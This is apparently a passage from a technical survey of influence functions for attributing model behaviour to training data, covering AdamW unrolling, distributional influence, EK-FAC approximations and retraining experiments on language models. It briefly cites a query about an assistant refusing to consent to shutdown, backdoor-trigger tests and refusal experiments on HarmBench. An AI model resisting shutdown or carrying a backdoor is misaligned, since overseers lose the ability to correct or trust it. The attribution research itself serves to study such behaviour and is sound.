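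Deng and colleagues divide the error into three parts: a mismatch between the formula and the actual training procedure, the approximations in the formula, and numerical noise from the hardware. The main mismatch was the optimiser. Most unrolled formulas assume SGD, but many modern networks are trained with AdamW, which sets each update using running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. A change at one step therefore also affects later steps through these averages. Deng and colleagues track the derivatives of both averages alongside s, which triples the size of the recursion.

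The table gives rank correlations between estimated and actual effects for networks trained with AdamW, at the highest and lowest learning rates in the main comparison.

| Network and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
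| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but even the largest relative gain, from 0.015 to 0.090, left the estimate almost useless. The learning rate mattered at least as much, and the remaining error grew with both the learning rate and the number of steps after the removal. For examples removed near the end of a run, the ranking within a batch was nearly perfect at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. All of these runs were short, with only 64 steps for the Llama model, so the low correlation at its highest learning rate is a bad sign for full-length training.

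Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order Taylor approximation. But their method also replaces each Hessian with an average of products of the examples' gradients, and their experiments don't measure the two sources of error separately. They also estimate each example's error without retraining, and on MNIST the rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was 0.83 to 0.89.

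Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. This trade-off also appeared when they used the scores to choose training data. Of the four look-ahead lengths they tried with the perceptron, the best was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴.

### Predicting a distribution instead of one run

Fixing the batches and the initial parameters makes training repeatable, but the effect of deleting an example is still hard to predict. In a version of their paper subtitled *What do Influence Functions Sample?*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that deleting one example can shift the step at which every later example appears, and that small differences can lead training to a different region of parameter space. They therefore attribute changes in the distribution of models trained with random initial parameters and data orders to the training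 data.

An example's distributional influence is how deleting it changes the distribution of some output, such as a prediction. One can measure this by the change in the mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. To estimate distributional influence, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models, shift each one by its own estimated change, −s/n, and compare the shifted models with the originals.

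Their main theorem concerns s in a long SGD run. If the run approaches local minima, s approaches −H⁺∇L(z, θ) at those minima with probability one, apart from a component in the flat directions that depends on the run's history. Here H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. The proof compares SGD with the continuous equation

ds/dt = −Hs − ∇L(z, θ).

As the steps shrink, the noise from the random batches averages out and SGD follows this equation.

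The theorem does not require convexity or a unique minimum, but it has other conditions:

- The Hessian of R and the example's gradient are bounded and do not change abruptly.
- The step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1/t.
- The parameters and s stay bounded throughout the run.
- At the minima, ∇L has no component in the flat directions, and the non-zero curvatures stay above some positive number.
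- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps converges quickly enough.

Requiring s to stay bounded rules out unlimited growth, which would make the estimate useless. The exponential separation that Schioppa and colleagues measured suggests that the limit may be far away in practice. It does not contradict the theorem, because large growth during a finite run could still subside later.

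The theorem also describes a derivative, which can differ from the effect of deleting an example completely. In the example with two demands, let the initial θ₂ follow a standard normal distribution. With both training examples in the data, every run ends at θ₂ = 1. Without the second, θ₂ keeps its initial value, so its mean falls from 1 to 0 and its variance rises from 0 to 1. The influence formula predicts no change in the mean or the variance.

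A second theorem replaces SGD with a Boltzmann distribution, which gives parameters θ a probability density proportional to exp(−βR(θ)). As β grows, the probability concentrates on the global minima of R. Suppose we move each minimum θ by εr(θ) to approximate the distribution for the upweighted objective. Since ∇R is zero there, the part of the new objective value that depends on r is

ε²[½rᵀHr + ∇L(z, θ)ᵀr],

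up to terms of order ε³. This is lowest when Hr = −∇L(z, θ), so the influence formula gives the best small shift. The theorem assumes that L is constant across the global minima, because otherwise even a tiny ε would favour some of them over the others. It also describes SGD only so far as SGD's results resemble a Boltzmann distribution, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest by analogy but don't prove.

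To check the first theorem, they trained a small network on the concrete data. The correlation between the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions reached about 90% late in training, and it was higher for smaller step sizes. This supports the theorem, but the experiment compares the two estimates only with each other, not with the results of retraining.

They also compared unrolled differentiation with actual leave-one-out retraining. With single runs, the correlation was close to zero. When they averaged over hundreds of random seeds, chosen independently for the original and retrained models, the correlation between the predicted and actual means approached 90%. This supports their view that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not fundamentally flawed.

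Different measures of distributional influence ranked different data highest. Among random subsets of the training data, the 10% with the largest effect on the mean and the 10% with the largest effect on the variance overlapped by 8% for the concrete dataset and 11% for MNIST, about what chance would produce. Influence functions found MNIST images whose removal lowered the variance. But when Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random 10% subsets of the data and trained 50 models on each remaining set, only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance well.

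## Large language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a training sequence is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. A sequence is therefore an ordinary training example z with a loss L(z, θ), and the influence formula can be written unchanged, although much of its derivation no longer holds.

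### From the derivation to a usable formula

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) calculates influence for four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. It estimates how a model would differ if the data for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, contained one more copy of a sequence. Adding a copy sets ε to 1/n instead of the −1/n used for removal, which only reverses the sign of the first-order estimate.

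*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) begins with the response function θ̂(ε) but replaces it with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), because a large network has no unique minimiser and pretraining stops before the gradient is zero. The zero-gradient condition then holds at the final parameters θₛ, and the matrix to invert is G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and λ is the damping strength.

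The chain rule carries over unchanged. The output of interest is the log-probability of a particular completion after a particular prompt, such as an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. With f for that log-probability, the influence is

−∇f(θₛ)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ).

A positive score means that increasing the weight on z makes the completion more likely. This sign convention is the opposite of the one for test loss, where a helpful example has a negative influence.

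The linear approximation in ε should also be most accurate here, because one sequence is a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. On the scale Grosse and colleagues report, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. For eight completions they examined in the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. Each completion thus seems to depend on a large number of sequences, so retraining without a single sequence would be a poor test even if it were practical.

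Grosse and colleagues also restrict the calculation to the weights of the fully connected layers. They hold all other parameters fixed, including those of the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Their estimate therefore misses any influence that acts through the fixed parameters.

### An inverse built layer by layer

For 52 billion parameters, the full matrix G would have more than 10²¹ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces it with much smaller matrices. It first ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of G per layer. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP weights, and the gradient for each weight is the product of one input and one output slope (the derivative of the log-probability with respect to an output). K-FAC treats the inputs and the output slopes as statistically independent. The block then becomes the Kronecker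 product of an M × M matrix A, which contains average products of inputs, and a P × P matrix S, which contains average products of output slopes. The Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other, and its inverse is the Kronecker product of A⁻¹ and S⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a program can therefore invert two matrices with a million entries each instead of one with a trillion.

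Both simplifications can change the answer. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with an input of 2 and an output slope of 1 for one token, and an input of 1 and a slope of 2 for another. The gradient is 2 for both tokens, so the average squared gradient is 4. K-FAC averages the squared inputs and the squared slopes separately and multiplies the results, which gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Grosse and colleagues use EK-FAC, which keeps the eigenvectors of the Kronecker product but re-estimates the eigenvalues from the actual gradients. With one weight, this gives the correct value of 4.

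EK-FAC doesn't restore the interactions between layers. In the earlier network with the output θ₁θ₂x, all four entries of G are 1 at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1. If the two weights belong to different layers, the layer-by-layer version has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. For the example with the gradient (−1, −1), this doubles the influence from about (½, ½) to about (1, 1). It also changes the curvature along the direction (1, −1) from 0 to 1.

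For a square layer, EK-FAC needs about three times as much memory as the weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues therefore also split each of A and S into two blocks. On the 810-million-parameter model, this split changed the estimates only slightly.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* sets λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. The penalty on movement therefore differs from layer to layer, and a different rule for λ would define a different PBRF.

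### What the check against the PBRF covered

Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates on small networks for tabular data and images, and on the 810-million-parameter language model. For each chosen output, they took 500 training examples and compared the estimates with the PBRF, which they found by minimising the substitute objective. For the language model, they minimised it only approximately.

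EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as the iterative solver LiSSA did, and took far less time when there were several outputs to explain. Both agreed with the PBRF better than the plain inner product of the two gradients did. This supports the approximate inverse at 810 million parameters, but the paper does not repeat the check on the larger models, which produced most of its findings. It also states that it did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of interest.

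Another comparison on the smallest model used a query in which a sentence about measuring inflation is completed with "the Consumer Price Index". Of the 50 sequences with the highest EK-FAC scores, 36 contained a keyword from the query, compared with 10 for the inner product. The EK-FAC list therefore looks more plausible, but a shared keyword is not evidence that a sequence affected the model.

### Three explanations for a poor result

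If the highest-scoring examples look irrelevant, or removing them has no effect, an assumption of the derivation may have failed, so that even the exact formula would not predict the result of retraining. Alternatively, the approximate inverse may be poor, so that the computed score differs from the formula's value. Or the score may be correct but the test measures something else, such as which examples resemble the query.

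These problems need different experiments. To test the inverse, a researcher can compare the scores with the PBRF, as Grosse and colleagues did, or try several inverses on the same task. Testing the assumptions requires retraining, and a failure counts against them only if the inverse is known to be good. To test whether resemblance matters, a researcher can retrain without the examples that most resemble the query and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

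### Tests that expect influential examples to resemble the query

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions work poorly on these models. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, by training them further on small, specialised data sets. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For each test case, they treated the training examples of the same kind as the influential ones. If the model gave a harmful answer, for example, an influence function was correct if it picked out one of 20 harmful training examples.

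The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was of the expected kind. DataInf is a fast approximation of the inverse. The last column compares the model's internal activations on the two texts, without using an influence formula.

| Task | Gradient inner product | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
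| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Ten kinds of sentence transformation | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors with five different triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

Picking an example at random would succeed 8% of the time in the second row. The 0.1% rate is far lower, so something must have systematically pushed harmless examples to the top. This may be due to gradient length, since a few examples with very long gradients can rank at the top for almost every query. Later studies rescale the scores to prevent this.

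LiSSA's results are almost the same as the inner product's throughout, so its curvature correction seems to have had very little effect. To explain this, Li and colleagues offer a theorem that (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ if the Hessian has low rank. Low rank alone is not enough, because it makes the two matrices agree only in flat directions, and under the usual classification loss, training gradients have no component in the flat directions of G. The inverse therefore reduces to I/λ for these gradients only if λ is large compared with the curvature, or if the solver stops very early. Either would be a fault in the approximation, so the experiment cannot show how an accurate inverse would have performed.

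Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the rate of harmful answers changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and by 90.71 with the harmful data. This objection doesn't apply to the influence on an output, because the chain rule multiplies the parameter change by the slope of the output in each direction, so two parameter changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects.

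The same fine-tuning runs show that the 20 harmful examples mattered as a group. The model gave harmful answers to 90.48% of the test prompts after training on the mixed data, and to 0.48% after training on harmless data alone. But if any 19 of the examples are enough to teach the behaviour, removing one changes little, and a low score for each would be correct. Li and colleagues never removed individual examples, so they cannot tell whether a low score is wrong or correctly measures the small effect of removing one example.

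Sindlinger and colleagues confirmed by retraining that their chosen examples mattered before they tested any scores. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained each without the sentences that had a particular property. One property was containing words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation nearby. Removing those sentences lowered the largest model's accuracy on test sentences of this kind by 32 points, from 86%. They kept only the test cases that the model got right when trained on all the data and wrong when trained on the filtered data.

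To isolate the property, they scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". They then calculated what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

| Property | Highest share among the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are" with words such as "few" | 86% |
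| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | 51% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

They compared three treatments of curvature. GradSim ignores it, TrackStar estimates it from products of the gradients, and K-FAC uses the Kronecker factors. GradSim was always the weakest, K-FAC was the best for all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar was the best for facts. Since everything else stayed the same, the quality of the inverse must account for part of the poor results. The comparison doesn't show how much an even better inverse would help, and all three methods worked on compressed gradients.

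The sentences without the property were often relevant too. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" might teach the model something about matching pronouns. For facts, 66% of the top sentences that K-FAC found in Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, while 19% mentioned both. Some of these sentences may be errors. Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to the same length, which they blame for the many short fragments that rank highly. Others may have affected the prediction, but a test that counts only sentences with the property cannot separate them from the errors.

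Simple word matching found sentences with "himself" or "herself" perfectly, beating every influence method at that task. This result supports using a search engine to find similar text, but it isn't evidence that the matched sentences had the largest effect on the model.

### Tests that retrain without the selected examples

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removed the kind of sentence that is marked as an error in such a count. They trained five language models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they excluded every sentence that a hand-written filter identified as containing the construction. From the rest, they took the 60,000 sentences with the highest EK-FAC scores, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch without them.

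The design addresses several earlier difficulties. A count of correct answers has no useful gradient, so Dai and colleagues differentiated a smooth loss that falls as the model's preference for the grammatical sentence in a pair grows. They used separate pairs for scoring and for measuring the effect. They retrained each model with the same initial parameters and data order as its original, and in a control run they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency.

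Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. Averaged over the models, the additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on another phenomenon by only 0.3 points. The largest losses generally came from phenomena that the original models had not learned well, so those figures deserve less weight.

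The study also distinguishes influence from resemblance. Removing the influential sentences did more damage than removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, it also did more damage than removing 60,000 random sentences that contained the construction, although other direct examples stayed in the data. For any phenomenon, at most 34% of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences before filtering contained the construction. A test that counted only those as correct would have rejected most of the list, even though the study showed that sentences without the construction affected learning.

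This is good evidence that EK-FAC scores can find groups that matter to a small model trained from scratch, but it doesn't validate the formula's numbers. Dai and colleagues divided each score by a measure of the size of the sentence's own gradient, which changes the ranking, and they compared groups without checking predicted effects against actual ones. They interpret influence through the PBRF, not as a direct prediction of retraining. They also didn't vary the inverse, so the results can't show how much of the success depends on EK-FAC.

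In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result from the same kind of intervention. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they scored each training example by its influence on the average log-probability of suitable responses to 300 such questions. They selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and called the two groups helpful and harmful. They then retrained from the same base model with the selected examples either deleted or given double weight.

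Neither change reliably had the predicted effect. The results were unstable during training, were not consistently better than the unmodified model's, and were sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Trying other weights did not reveal a consistent relationship between the weight and the effect.

The selected examples had a much clearer effect when Luo and colleagues kept the questions but rewrote the answers. The model abstained more often when the new answers were abstentions, and less often when they were attempts to respond. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting randomly selected examples.

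They repeated the experiment on the largest model's refusals of unsafe requests. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a higher score means safer behaviour. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Helpful group | Harmful group | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deletion | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
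| Answers rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the helpful group should have raised the score, and doubling that of the harmful group should have lowered it. In both cases the score moved slightly in the opposite direction, but random selection also changed it by up to 0.035, so differences of this size mean little. Rewriting answers to comply had a large effect for every group, and the largest for the helpful one. Rewriting them to refuse had little effect on this benchmark but more on some others, and it made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

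The derivation also covers replacing z by z′, although Luo and colleagues present rewriting as something the formula doesn't predict. The original score doesn't predict the effect of rewriting, but the effect can be estimated using the difference between the gradients of z′ and z. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with answers rewritten to abstain, the scores rose sharply, and those of the harmful group changed from negative to positive, so the formula predicts the right direction for this kind of rewriting. It may also help explain why rewriting is stronger. A model already fits the original answers fairly well, so their gradients may be short, while a new answer that contradicts what the model has learned has a long gradient.

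The failure of deletion and double weighting still needs explaining, since these are the changes the scores are supposed to predict. Deletion worked for Dai and colleagues, who removed about 2.5% of their data on the basis of EK-FAC scores. One important difference is that their models learned everything from the edited corpus, whereas a fine-tuned model gets most of its behaviour from pretraining. Grosse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning has far more parameters than its data can determine, so the result depends heavily on the starting point and the optimiser, which the formula leaves out. If this explains the failure, an assumption of the derivation does not hold.

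The problem may also lie in the outcome that Luo and colleagues measured. They differentiated the log-probability of fixed responses but counted how often the model abstained in its own words, and the log-probability can change without changing that count. Measuring the log-probability of the same 300 responses after each deletion would help separate the explanations. If it changed as predicted, the scores were right and the count of abstentions was too indirect a test. Otherwise, the error would come from the inverse or the assumptions, and a comparison with the PBRF for the same fine-tuned model could show which.
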